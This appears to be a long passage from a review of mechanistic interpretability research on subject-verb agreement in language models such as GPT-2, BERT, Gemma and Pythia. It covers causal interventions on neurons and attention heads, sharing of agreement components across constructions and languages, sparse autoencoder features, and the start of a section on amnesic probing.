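The total effect measures how strongly the model's verb preference depends on the subject's number, which describes it more precisely than Finlayson and colleagues' reading of it as the model's overall preference for the correct verb. If y_sg were 2 and y_pl were 0.0001, the total effect would again be 4,999, even though the model would get the singular sentence wrong. A general bias toward plural verbs raises one ratio and lowers the other by the same factor, so it cancels out in the product.

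To compare how well the model handles singular and plural subjects, the paper defines the grammaticality margin as 1/y, the probability of the right verb divided by that of the wrong one. In the example, the margin is 1/0.02 = 50 for the singular subject and 1/0.01 = 100 for the plural. Their product, 5,000, equals the total effect plus 1. Margins of 50 to 100 in the two versions of the sentence are therefore enough to produce a total effect in the thousands.

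### One neuron against the whole swap

The indirect effect of a neuron uses the same ratio. The prompt stays "The athlete", but one neuron is set to the value it had for "The athletes", and the rest of the network runs as usual. If y_sg rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the indirect effect is 0.03/0.02 − 1 = 0.5. The model still gives "confuses" about 33 times the probability of "confuse".

On a logarithmic scale, a neuron with an effect of 0.5 accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 5,000, or 4.8 percent, of a total effect of 4,999, although 0.5 is only about a hundredth of a percent of 4,999. Independent effects on a ratio multiply, as with gender bias, so 21 such neurons could together raise y by a factor of 1.5²¹, or about 4,988, nearly the effect of changing the word.

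### How strongly the models respond to number

When the verb directly followed the subject, GPT-2's average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. Vig and colleagues had measured effects below 250 for gender bias. Models with random weights had total effects near zero in every structure, so the response to grammatical number comes from training.

Effects did not grow steadily with model size, although Finlayson and colleagues had expected them to because earlier tests had found larger models more accurate. GPT-2 medium had the largest effects in most structures with attractors, and the two smallest models had the largest effects after adverbs. Accuracy can easily improve without a matching increase in total effect. If a larger model corrects a near miss by moving y from 1.1 to 0.9, its total effect hardly changes.

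Attractors between subject and verb reduced the effect. Singular and plural attractors reduced it by similar amounts in a prepositional phrase, but plural attractors reduced it more in a relative clause. Omitting "that" from the relative clause changed little in most cases.

Total effects were higher with one or two adverbs between subject and verb than in simple agreement, whereas attractor phrases reduced them. "Openly and deliberately" puts as many words between subject and verb as "behind the cars" does, so distance alone can't explain the reduction. Jumelet and colleagues also found no harm from distance by itself in their multilingual comparison four years later.

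The reason adverbs help is less clear. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which increases the probability of both verb forms, but that of the correct form more. In an appendix, they plot the probabilities on a logarithmic scale, and both forms rise by visually similar amounts after an adverb. They point out that the same distance on a logarithmic scale is a larger increase in probability higher up the scale.

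That is true, but it doesn't explain the larger total effect. Suppose an adverb makes each form ten times as probable, so that the right verb goes from 0.1 to 1 percent and the wrong one from 0.002 to 0.02 percent. The right verb gains much more probability, but it is still 50 times as probable as the wrong one, and the total effect depends only on such ratios. For the total effect to rise, the right verb's probability has to grow by a larger factor than the wrong one's.

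Adverbs may produce some of the gain by removing other readings of the wrong verb form. After "The lawyer", "like" is wrong as a verb but can be a preposition, as in "The lawyer like her sister before her". The preposition is much less likely after "The lawyer gently". The paper does not test this explanation, which would apply only to some of the verbs.

### What an average of ratios hides

All these totals are averages over prompts and verbs, and averages of ratios can be misleading. If 1 plus the total effect is 100 for one prompt and 10,000 for another, the ordinary mean is 5,050, which mostly reflects the prompt to which the model responded more strongly. The geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms, is 1,000.

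With 300 prompts, one extreme value can determine the average effect. If the value were 100 for 299 prompts and 1,000,000 for the last, the ordinary mean would be 3,433, in the middle of the range reported for simple agreement, while the geometric mean would be 103. A larger model could therefore respond more strongly to grammatical number on almost every prompt and still have a smaller average effect, because its values on a few prompts were less extreme.

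This matters most when comparing model sizes, where the effects differ by at most a factor of five. It also affects the comparison between architectures. Transformer-XL's total effects were much smaller than GPT-2's, while XLNet's were similar to GPT-2's except in sentences with relative clauses. Averaging logarithms would show whether these differences hold for typical prompts. It would also connect the results to the behavioural tests, since the logarithm of 1 plus the total effect is the sum of the model's log-probability margins on the singular and plural versions.

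### The advantage of plural subjects

In GPT-2 medium, the grammaticality margin was larger for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, whether the attractor was singular or plural. For both singular and plural subjects, the margin was larger when the attractor matched the subject in number. The interaction between subject number and attractor number was strongest within relative clauses. When the noun before the clause was plural, as in "The friends that the lawyer", the margin fell sharply for singular subjects and rose sharply for plural ones.

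Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 is better at agreement with plural subjects, perhaps because it uses the plural verb as a default. The LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues also did better with plural subjects when an attractor intervened, which they explained by word frequency. "Confuses" goes only with a third-person singular subject, while "confuse" is also the infinitive and goes with "I", "you" and "we". A network that defaults to the more common form will therefore tend to produce "confuse".

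The grammaticality margin can't distinguish a general preference for plural verbs from better handling of plural subjects. If a model with a margin of 70.7 for both singular and plural subjects were changed to favour plural verbs everywhere by a factor of 1.41, its margins would become 50 and 100, as in the earlier example, but its total effect would stay the same. With "is" and "are", by contrast, the singular form is more common, and the small models that Michaelov and Arnett followed through training preferred "is" early on.

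### Two patterns across the layers

Finlayson and colleagues measured the indirect effect of every neuron, selected the 5 percent with the highest effects in each layer, and plotted their average effect by layer.

In GPT-2, the effect kept rising towards the top of the network when the verb directly followed its subject. In all other structures, it peaked at layer 0 (the word embeddings) and more notably in the upper-middle layers, then fell sharply to zero at the top. Even a single adverb between subject and verb produced this second pattern. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. In XLNet, all structures had a similar pattern, with effects approaching zero in the last layer.

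A GPT-2 with random weights had only a tiny peak at layer 0 and almost no effect in the layers above. Larger trained models had lower peaks, spread over more layers, which the paper takes as a sign that they spread the computation across more neurons. Some decline is to be expected, because one neuron is a smaller share of a layer with 1,600 neurons than of a layer with 768.

The paper interprets the two patterns as two mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. This would agree with the LSTM results. The paper also suggests that XLNet has a single mechanism because training on many word orders kept it from developing separate ones for short and long distances.

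### Whether two patterns mean two mechanisms

A plot of indirect effects by layer depends on which word's neurons the researcher changes. Finlayson and colleagues do not specify the word, but they follow Vig and colleagues, who changed neurons at the word they had swapped, which here would be the subject.

GPT-2 predicts the next word from the representation of the last word in the prefix. In the prefix "The athlete", the last word is the subject. A top-layer neuron at "athlete" feeds directly into the scores for "confuses" and "confuse", so it can have a large effect.

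In "The kids gently", GPT-2 predicts the verb from the representation of "gently". A neuron at "kids" can affect the verb only if a later layer's attention carries its information to "gently". A top-layer neuron at "kids" has no later layer, so its indirect effect must be zero. Neurons slightly lower down have only a few layers left in which this transfer can happen.

The fall to zero would therefore occur however the model computes agreement, and it would occur after a single adverb, as the paper reports. The zero is also good evidence that the researchers changed the neurons at the subject, since top-layer neurons at the last word could have affected the prediction directly.

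This explanation also fits XLNet's single pattern, which may have nothing to do with the model's unusual training. XLNet predicts a word from a separate placeholder for that word, instead of from the word before it. Even when the subject comes right before the verb, as in "The athlete", the subject's top-layer neurons can't affect the verb's prediction, so the effect should fall to zero in every structure.

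Results from other models suggest that position is not the whole explanation. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) repeated the analysis with models that included several versions of BERT. BERT learns to fill in a hidden word anywhere in a sentence, and it predicts the word at that word's own position. The subject is never at that position, yet simple agreement still differed from agreement across a phrase. They also found little or no overlap between the neurons with the strongest effects on agreement and those for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable", so simple agreement is less likely to be just a matter of familiar pairs.

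Mueller and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, nevertheless concluded that they could not tell from their results whether the model has two mechanisms or one mechanism whose output it uses differently. With one mechanism, the steps could be the same whether the subject and verb are adjacent or separated by a phrase, except that when they are separated, the model also has to move the subject's grammatical number to the word from which it predicts the verb.

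In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) observed this extra step in Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. They used sentences such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has" and changed activations at every word, including the last. At the subject, changes in early layers had a large effect. Attention then carried the subject's number to the last word, mainly in layer 13, and later components at that word raised the probability of the matching verb. So the upper layers do matter in long-distance agreement, but at the last word rather than at the subject.

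The LSTM study had stronger evidence for two mechanisms because removing different neurons impaired agreement in different kinds of sentence. A similar test in GPT-2 would disable the neurons that matter most in simple agreement and check whether the model still gets agreement across a phrase right, then do the reverse. Finlayson and colleagues did not run this test, although they checked whether the same neurons had large effects in different structures.

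### Which neurons the structures share

For each pair of structures, Finlayson and colleagues calculated what share of the top 5 percent of neurons in a layer the two structures had in common. They wanted to see whether structures that a linguist would call similar shared more of these neurons.

This required a measure of similarity between structures, so the researchers described each structure by seven features: whether anything separates the subject from the verb, the number of words between them, whether there is an adverb, a relative clause, a prepositional phrase or an attractor, and whether the attractor is singular or plural. Simple agreement and agreement across one adverb differ in separation, in the presence of an adverb and by one word in distance. Simple agreement and agreement across a prepositional phrase differ in separation, in the presence of the phrase and the attractor,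 in the attractor's grammatical number and by three words in distance, so they count as less similar. The researchers converted these differences into similarity scores from 0 to 100, then added up the gaps between the scores and the percentages of shared neurons. A lower sum means a better match.

| Model | Best-matching layer | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 21 of 24 | 443 |
| Transformer-XL | 15 of 18 | 510 |
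| XLNet | 8 of 12 | 486 |

The paper concludes that GPT-2 shares neurons between structures in a way that matches human intuitions about syntax, but the evidence is suggestive at most. The researchers used their own intuitions, and doubled the weight of distance after their first version rated some structures as more similar than seemed right to them. They also chose the best layer in each model after seeing the results. In the distilled GPT-2, whose layers the paper lists in full, the sum ranged from 510 to 677 before rising to 1,301 in the last layer. The gaps between the three architectures are smaller than this ordinary variation between layers.

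The jump in the last layer is plausibly due to noise. If neurons at the subject have no effect there in most structures, their rankings will be mostly arbitrary, and the lists will have little in common.

Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that XLNet's results are hard to reconcile with a single mechanism. If one mechanism handled every structure, the same neurons should appear for all of them. But XLNet shared fewer neurons between structures than the other models, with somewhat more overlap between similar structures. The researchers call its pattern noisier than Transformer-XL's, although by their measure XLNet matches the hypothesis slightly better.

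The conflict disappears if the number of layer patterns can differ from the number of mechanisms. The patterns show how strong the effect is in each layer, and the overlap shows which neurons produce it. Two separate groups of neurons in the same layers would give a single pattern, and one group could give two patterns if the researcher intervened on it at different stages of the computation. XLNet's similar curves are therefore compatible with several mechanisms, and GPT-2's two curves with one.

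### The strongest neurons, one at a time

Keeping only the top 5 percent of neurons in each layer favors positive effects, because the average of the highest values will usually be positive even if the effects are random. Finlayson and colleagues therefore repeated the plots with all neurons and found the same shapes at a lower level. This selection doesn't explain the shapes, but the effect sizes in the top 5 percent plots apply only to the neurons with the strongest effects.

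The selection also leaves out the neurons that push the model towards the wrong verb. Mueller and colleagues showed how much these neurons can matter by intervening on larger and larger groups, starting with the strongest neurons. In GPT-2 medium, on simple agreement, intervening on 17.5 percent of the neurons was enough to match the total effect. The effect rose until the group included 25 percent, then fell as they added the rest. In multilingual BERT, the total effect was close to zero, while the group with the largest effect reached about 340.

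Mueller and colleagues infer that behavioural tests underestimate how sensitive such models are to syntax, because other neurons mask the ones that track it. They may be right, but changing only the favourable neurons inflates the effect, as it did in the joint search by Yan and colleagues.

The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied is a small example of what testing neurons one at a time can miss. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) describes a search for groups of neurons that control number, repeated 25 times. Every run selected neuron 776, and 44 percent of the runs selected neuron 988. Every run also selected neurons 79 and 498, which Lakretz and colleagues had not found. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found that single neurons in language models can have strongly nonlinear effects, so the result of one substitution may not predict the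 result of a larger or smaller change. Finlayson and colleagues recommended intervening on groups of neurons as the next step.

### Why the attention heads seemed not to matter

Finlayson and colleagues tested the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with the swap-number intervention and found no consistent effect, even though some heads must move information about number if it has to get from the subject to a later word. In most structures, about as many heads had negative effects as positive ones, and the effects added up to roughly zero. One head in the last layer had a fairly consistent positive effect, but it was small. They suggest that the results may be noise.

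The method of Vig and colleagues makes this outcome likely because they changed only a head's attention weights, not the information it carries. That made sense for their sentences about nurses and farmers, where the pronoun can change which noun the head should attend to. In an agreement sentence, the head should attend to the subject in both versions. If its attention weights are the same for "kid" as for "kids", swapping them changes nothing, even if that head carries all the information about number.

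*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes attention heads that behave much like this. Some attend strongly from the verb's position to the subject. Others spread their attention over the earlier words, and this pattern hardly changes when the subject switches between singular and plural. The paper bases these descriptions on visual inspection of attention maps and does not present them as conclusive.

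Finlayson and colleagues also set each head to zero, which gave more consistent results. One head in the lowest layer had a strong effect in every structure, but it always attended to the second word of the prompt. In "The athlete" or "The mother behind the cars", the second word is the subject, so a head that only attends to a fixed position would appear to contribute to agreement. In the highest layers, many heads together had a positive effect, except in the sentences with adverbs. Setting a head to zero removes everything it does, so these effects may not be specific to number.

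Later studies replaced the head's output, which includes the information it carries. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that one head in layer 13 had by far the clearest role. Its output at the last word differed between singular and plural subjects along a single direction, and shifting the output along that direction reversed the number of the predicted verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also identifies one head in Pythia-1B that carries grammatical number to the word from which the model predicts the verb. Because these studies used different models, they do not show which heads produce agreement in GPT-2 small, but they do show that the null result of 2021 is weak evidence against a role for attention heads.

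## Whether different constructions and languages share agreement components

Finlayson and colleagues found that different sentence structures shared many of their strongest agreement neurons in GPT-2, but that the pattern across layers depended on whether the subject was next to the verb or separated from it. Later studies have tested whether models also use the same components for other types of agreement and in other languages. Their results range from almost no sharing to a single attention head used for agreement in two languages, partly because the studies define sharing differently.

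### The thirty strongest neurons

Mueller and colleagues translated the 2021 templates into French, German, Dutch and Finnish and repeated the swap-number intervention, one neuron at a time. Their two multilingual models were XGLM, which predicts text from left to right and has 25,600 neurons by their count, and multilingual BERT, which has 9,984. For each sentence structure, they took the 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects, then counted how many of these neurons different structures shared.

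Two random sets of 30 neurons from multilingual BERT have only an 8.6 percent chance of sharing any, so an overlap of a few neurons is meaningful. In English, the neurons for all the agreement structures overlapped significantly in both models, including those for simple agreement and agreement across a phrase. A multilingual BERT with random weights showed almost no overlap. The neurons for common word pairs and for plausible combinations such as "red apple" had little or no overlap with the agreement neurons. Mueller and colleagues' results show a partial overlap between the neurons for subjects next to the verb and those for subjects separated from it, although their abstract describes the two sets as distinct.

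Two languages shared far fewer neurons. In XGLM, the overlap between English and French was still significant for every pair of structures, but it was no larger when the two structures matched, which suggests that the shared neurons are not tied to one type of sentence. In multilingual BERT, most overlaps between languages were not significant. In both models, however, the effects had similar patterns across the layers in every language, so different neurons in the same layers seem to have similar functions.

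A list of 30 neurons covers only 0.12 percent of the neurons in XGLM. In the same paper, intervening on larger and larger groups kept increasing the effect on simple agreement in English until the group included 16.5 percent of the neurons, or about 4,200. For agreement across a relative clause, nearly every added group increased the effect. Two languages could therefore share most of the neurons that affect agreement and still differ in the top 30.

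### Verbs, determiners and pronouns

English determiners also agree with their nouns ("these cats"), and reflexive pronouns with the words they refer to ("the girl hurt herself"). *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared both with subject-verb agreement in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. It used BLiMP, which contains 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns.

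The researchers ran each model on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence in every pair and recorded the size of each neuron's activation at the last token. For each pattern, they selected the 1 percent of neurons that best distinguished the two versions. Selections from two halves of the same data shared 63 to 95 percent of their neurons. When the researchers randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to about 1 percent.

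| Selections compared | Neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Two patterns of determiner-noun agreement | 68.9% |
| Two patterns of subject-verb agreement | 40.3% |
| Two patterns of pronoun agreement | 23.1% |
| Two different types of agreement | 15.3–23.2% |
| Agreement and a change in meaning only | 13.3% |
| Agreement and other grammatical patterns | 5.7–8.2% |
| Two random selections | 1% |

The different types of agreement clearly have more in common with one another than with the rest of grammar, but the control for meaning makes this less impressive. In that control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which left the sentences grammatical but often odd. The neurons that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement neurons almost as much as the neurons for some types of agreement overlapped with each other. Part of the shared response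 may therefore be a reaction to any unexpected noun or verb.

Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced accuracy on new pairs of the same pattern by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek 7B to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. This shows that many of the neurons matter for the pattern used to find them, but showing that the overlap matters would require disabling the neurons for one type of agreement and measuring accuracy on another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses primarily correlational.

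The method also selects neurons that respond once the model has read the wrong word. Different neurons may carry the subject's number forward before the verb appears.

### Attention heads that help only across a distance

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for shared attention heads in sentences that do not test agreement. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. With "that" instead of "who", the verb still needs an object, such as "her". Linguists call the link between "who" and the empty position after "liked" a filler-gap dependency.

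The researchers copied each attention head's output from one version of a sentence into the other and measured how much the probabilities of possible next words changed. In Pythia-1B, three heads in the middle layers stood out across seven constructions of this kind, from questions to relative clauses. A control task about capital cities produced a different pattern. They found no common set of heads for words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question.

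They then multiplied the three heads' activations by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Subject-verb agreement improved, but only in sentences with a distracting phrase or clause between subject and verb. This supports the idea that agreement over a distance needs an extra step, and suggests that this step is not specific to agreement. The evidence is indirect, though, because the heads may affect the verb without carrying the subject's number, and sentences without a distractor may have left less room for improvement.

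### Using one language's number signal in another

In Gemma 2B, the attention head that carries the subject's number in English also carries it in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used English sentences to find a direction in the head's output that represents number. When they added this direction to the head's output at the last word of Spanish prefixes with singular subjects, the model switched to plural verbs. When they subtracted it for prefixes with plural subjects, the model switched to singular verbs. The model's other top predictions hardly changed.

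One neuron in the same layer responds to this signal. In both languages, its positive activations promote plural verbs and its negative activations promote singular ones. The sharing is only partial, because the model also uses some last-layer neurons for Spanish that it does not use for English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb with both singular and plural subjects, but reversed it only with plural subjects.

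Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested such transfer in four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They covered 15 languages, though not every language has every construction. For agreement, they used sentences like "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and close translations of them.

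Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction **a** of length 1 so that an intervention along it changes the verb. If **b** is a word's representation in the original sentence and **s** is its representation in the other version, the intervention replaces **b** with

**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**

The intervention changes only the part of **b** that lies along the direction **a**. To test transfer from English to Italian, the researchers trained **a** on English pairs, then used it to exchange information between the two versions of an Italian sentence.

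A trained direction might change the output for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. Boguraev and colleagues therefore kept the prefixes but measured the effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car" or "The men beside the car". A direction specific to verb agreement should have little effect on this pair. However, "run" fits the plural subject, so a true number direction might shift the pair slightly, making the control a little stricter than intended. They also applied each direction to the other two constructions in their study, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies.

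Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than either control in all four models. It was weaker between languages with less similar syntax, and model size had no significant effect of its own. In mGPT, the only one of the four with open training data, the amount of text in a language correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well its agreement direction transferred, though this estimate came from a small number of languages.

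In Kumon and Yanaka's filler-gap experiments, directions trained this way did not generalise to sentences with new vocabulary, whereas copying activations gave consistent results. This is a reason for caution about the method. Boguraev and colleagues did find transfer to another language, which involves new vocabulary, and to new pairs of output words. But their sentences are translations of one another, so the transfer could depend on matching word meanings.

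Boguraev and colleagues reply that a mere translation effect would not depend on how similar the languages' syntax is. Their data weaken this argument by showing that languages with similar syntax also tend to share more cognates and tokens. Transfer between languages with different scripts is better evidence, since these languages share few tokens.

Estimates of how much languages share are lower when based on neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement neurons for English and Russian overlapped by 10.0 percent on average, and those for English and Chinese by 2.2 percent. For subject-verb agreement alone, overlaps across 90 languages ranged from zero, for example between Tamil and Breton, to 71.8 percent between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages for which they had complete syntactic data, more similar languages shared more neurons.

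### A circuit for verb forms in GPT-2

A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model. It includes the connections because a list of important components does not show how they work together. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it with values from other inputs and check how well the model still performs the task.

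*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* describes a search among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The search ranked heads by their effect on the choice between two verb forms, such as "walks" and "walk", and added them to the circuit one at a time if accuracy improved. It started with singular names, then added heads for harder prompts.

| Prompts | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model |
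|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name ("Alice") | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Two names ("Alice and Bob") | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation ("Alice does not") | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Introductory word ("Surprisingly, Alice") | 82 | 78% | 91% |
| All variations combined | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The paper reports that five of the original 12 heads are involved in every setting. But each larger circuit was an extension of the first, so the first circuit's heads would appear in all of them. Removing the five heads sharply reduced performance, which is better evidence that they matter, though removing heads that matter for many tasks would have the same effect.

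The first circuit is also a weak basis for claims about agreement. With only singular names, a model could score 100 percent by always preferring "walks". For two names, the circuit was barely better than guessing. The search left out the feed-forward layers, which revise each word's vector separately and may do much of the computation. The growth from 12 heads to 125 therefore reflects the search as much as it reflects GPT-2.

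### Following a plural noun through Pythia-70m

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to describe a model's activations in more specific terms. It rewrites a vector **h** as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

**h** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + z₃**d**₃ + …

Each direction **d** is called a feature, and its coefficient z is the feature's strength. "Sparse" means almost all the strengths are zero for any given vector. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun".

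Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with 512 numbers in each vector. The main autoencoders had thousands of features but could use only 32 for each vector. The researchers then traced how plural nouns lead to plural verbs.

One of their interventions concerns how a plural-noun feature in the first feed-forward layer influences a later feature that promotes plural verbs. The strengths below are invented, but the final result matches the average they report for sentences with relative clauses.

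1. Run the model on "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". The noun feature has a strength of 1 at "dog" and 9 at "dogs". The verb feature, measured at "sees", has a strength of 2 in the singular sentence and 10 in the plural one.
2. Run the plural sentence again. At "dogs", subtract 8 times the noun feature's direction from the output of the first feed-forward layer, so that the feature has its singular strength of 1.
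3. Let the rest of the network run. The verb feature at "sees" now has a strength of 4.
4. Divide this change by the difference between the two original runs: (4 − 10)/(2 − 10) = 0.75.

Changing this one feature at the noun therefore moved the verb feature three quarters of the way to its singular value. To measure the effect on the model's output, Solinsky and Pakhomov applied the same calculation to a score of how strongly the model preferred singular verbs, based on 367 pairs of verb forms.

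A feature can promote plural verbs when raised even if the model does not normally use it for that purpose. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they raised it at the last word of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". In ordinary runs, the feature's strength depended on the noun inside the clause ("dog"), which is not the subject of the next verb. They therefore also required a feature to distinguish singular from plural subjects without intervention.

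### Shared number features, different routes

The sentence structures shared many plural-noun features, one of which had a strong effect in all four of the paper's datasets. How the noun's number reached the verb depended on the structure. In prefixes like "The man that the dogs", the next verb's subject is the last word, so its number does not have to move. In prefixes like "The dogs in the park", attention carried the number from the subject to the last word both directly and through the word right after the subject.

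This is the most detailed evidence so far on whether transformers have one agreement mechanism or two. Pythia-70m uses largely the same information about the noun whether the subject is next to the verb or further away, and some verb features are common to both cases. But it has extra steps for subjects that are further away, and a few verb features that matter only when the subject is adjacent. Finlayson and colleagues' proposal that models handle short and long distances separately is therefore partly right, at least for this small model.

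The second route also causes errors. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but the model copies the plural feature of "boys" onto the words of the clause, including "mother". When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature that carries this information at "mother", the model's preference for a singular verb increased. GPT-2 medium had the same weakness in the 2021 study.

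The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether the plural verb is the default. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that it is for GPT-2. In the other study, nearly all the number features identified in Pythia-70m marked plurals, and the model tended to choose a singular verb unless a plural noun suppressed it. In relative-clause sentences, removing the strongest plural feature from the word embeddings moved the verb preference 64 percent of the way to the singular. Adding it to a singular noun moved the preference only 21 percent of the way to the plural.

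Two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, also marked mainly plurals. Gemma had a similar imbalance, with 56 and 26 percent for its main feature, but the figures for Llama were 46 and 69 percent. These results do not directly contradict the 2021 study, which measured how well GPT-2 chose the right verb. A model can represent the singular as the absence of a plural mark and still be more accurate with plural subjects.

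Solinsky and Pakhomov checked only the noun features in the larger models, so the separate routes may exist only in Pythia-70m. They also could not explain how attention finds the subject. When they removed features from the vector that one important head uses to search the earlier words, 11.0 percent of the removals disrupted the transfer of grammatical number, compared with 11.6 percent when they removed random directions.

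### Models, components or measures

Within English, the newer studies mostly support the 2021 finding that different structures share some neurons. The results conflict most clearly on sharing across languages. Mueller and colleagues found few shared neurons, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà could change Spanish verbs with an English signal.

The choice of model explains some of this conflict. Mueller and colleagues used the same method on both models and found significant sharing between languages in XGLM but little in multilingual BERT. But the conflict persists in newer models. In Gemma 3 4B, English and Russian shared only a tenth of their selected agreement neurons.

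The choice of component probably matters more. An attention head's output can contain different information in different sentences, so two languages can use the same head without using the same neurons. A single direction can also be spread over hundreds of neurons, so that small differences change which ones rank highest. If the neurons' effects in two languages follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the top 1 percent for each language will have only about 13 percent of their neurons in common. Two languages with an overlap of 10 percent may therefore still be considerably similar.

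The position of the intervention may also contribute to the difference. Mueller and colleagues changed neurons at the subject, where the representation still contains much information about the specific word and its language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà changed the head's output at the last word, just before the model predicts a verb. Even in Pythia-70m, which was trained mostly on English, a feature that promotes plural verbs also promotes French "sont" and Portuguese "são". But Boguraev and colleagues found transfer at the subject too, so position cannot be the whole explanation.

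Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, provide direct evidence that the measure matters. They studied 29 languages in six models, using prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she". They replaced each attention head's output with its output for a different pronoun, recorded the effect, and calculated how strongly the heads' effects correlated between languages.

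The researchers scored the same kind of intervention in two ways. One score was the increase in the model's score for the correct ending. The other used Δ, the difference between the scores of the correct and the incorrect ending:

recovery = (Δ after replacement − Δ before) / (Δ with the correct pronoun − Δ before)

Among languages whose verbs agree with the subject, the correlations were higher and less variable with the second score. The first score also includes effects that make the correct ending more likely without helping the model choose between the two endings, and these effects seem to differ more between languages. The models and components were the same, so the choice of score alone changed the amount of sharing found.

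Only the first score works for languages such as Swedish, whose verbs don't change form to agree with the subject. By that score, English was more similar to languages with richer verb endings when the verb needed a third-person "-s" than when it did not. Since the language and the model are the same in both cases, the difference suggests that the shared heads are involved in choosing a verb ending.

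The correlations do not show that a head has the same effect in two languages, because Gidi and colleagues ignored the sign of each effect. A head that promotes the correct ending in one language and suppresses it in the other would count as a match. They did find that heads with large effects in both languages divided their attention among the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in much the same way. A stronger test would disable the heads that matter in one language and measure how much agreement worsens in another, compared with disabling equally influential heads that the two languages do not share.

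## Part of speech in BERT: removing information from a representation

The agreement studies mostly started from a component and measured its effect on the verb. In amnesic probing, a researcher instead chooses a property of words, deletes it from the model's representations and measures how much worse the model predicts words. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method to test whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is deleted.

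They tested six properties of words in a version of BERT whose representations have 768 neurons. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, such as noun, verb and determiner. Fine part of speech has 45, which also separate singular from plural nouns. Dependency has 41 labels, which give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. The other three properties are whether a word belongs to a name, whether it begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

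### Iterative nullspace projection

To delete a property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed mainly to remove gender and other sensitive attributes. For a property with two labels, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. The classifier is a direction **w**, and it labels a representation **x** by how far **x** extends along **w**.
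2. Remove that direction from every representation, which gives **x**′ = **x** − (**x**·**w** / **w**·**w**) **w**. Now **x**′·**w** = 0 for every word, so this classifier can no longer tell the words apart. (The vectors for which **x**·**w** = 0 make up the classifier's nullspace.)
3. Train a new classifier on the altered representations and repeat. Stop when a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

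With more labels, the classifier has one direction per label, so each round removes more.

Suppose representations have only two coordinates, with two nouns at (2, 1) and (2, 3) and two verbs at (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). The classifiers in these studies separate the groups where the gap between them is widest, which here is along the first coordinate. Projection sets that coordinate to 0, which moves the nouns to (0, 1) and (0, 3) and the verbs to (0, −1) and (0, 1). A new classifier can still label three of the four words correctly by calling a word a noun if its second coordinate is above 2. The next round therefore sets the second coordinate to 0 as well, which puts all four words at (0, 0) and removes all other information about them along with part of speech.

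### Two controls for collateral damage

Because projection can destroy so much, a drop in accuracy alone does not show that the model uses the property. The random-direction control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this lowers accuracy as much as removing the property does, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

The selectivity control tests whether other information disappeared along with the property. This is different from the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes. Elazar and colleagues added a short vector encoding the correct label to each altered representation and retrained the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. The test is fairly lenient, because retraining also helps the model make better use of the remaining information. Adding labels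 without removing anything raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery should slightly exceed the original accuracy.

### What BERT lost

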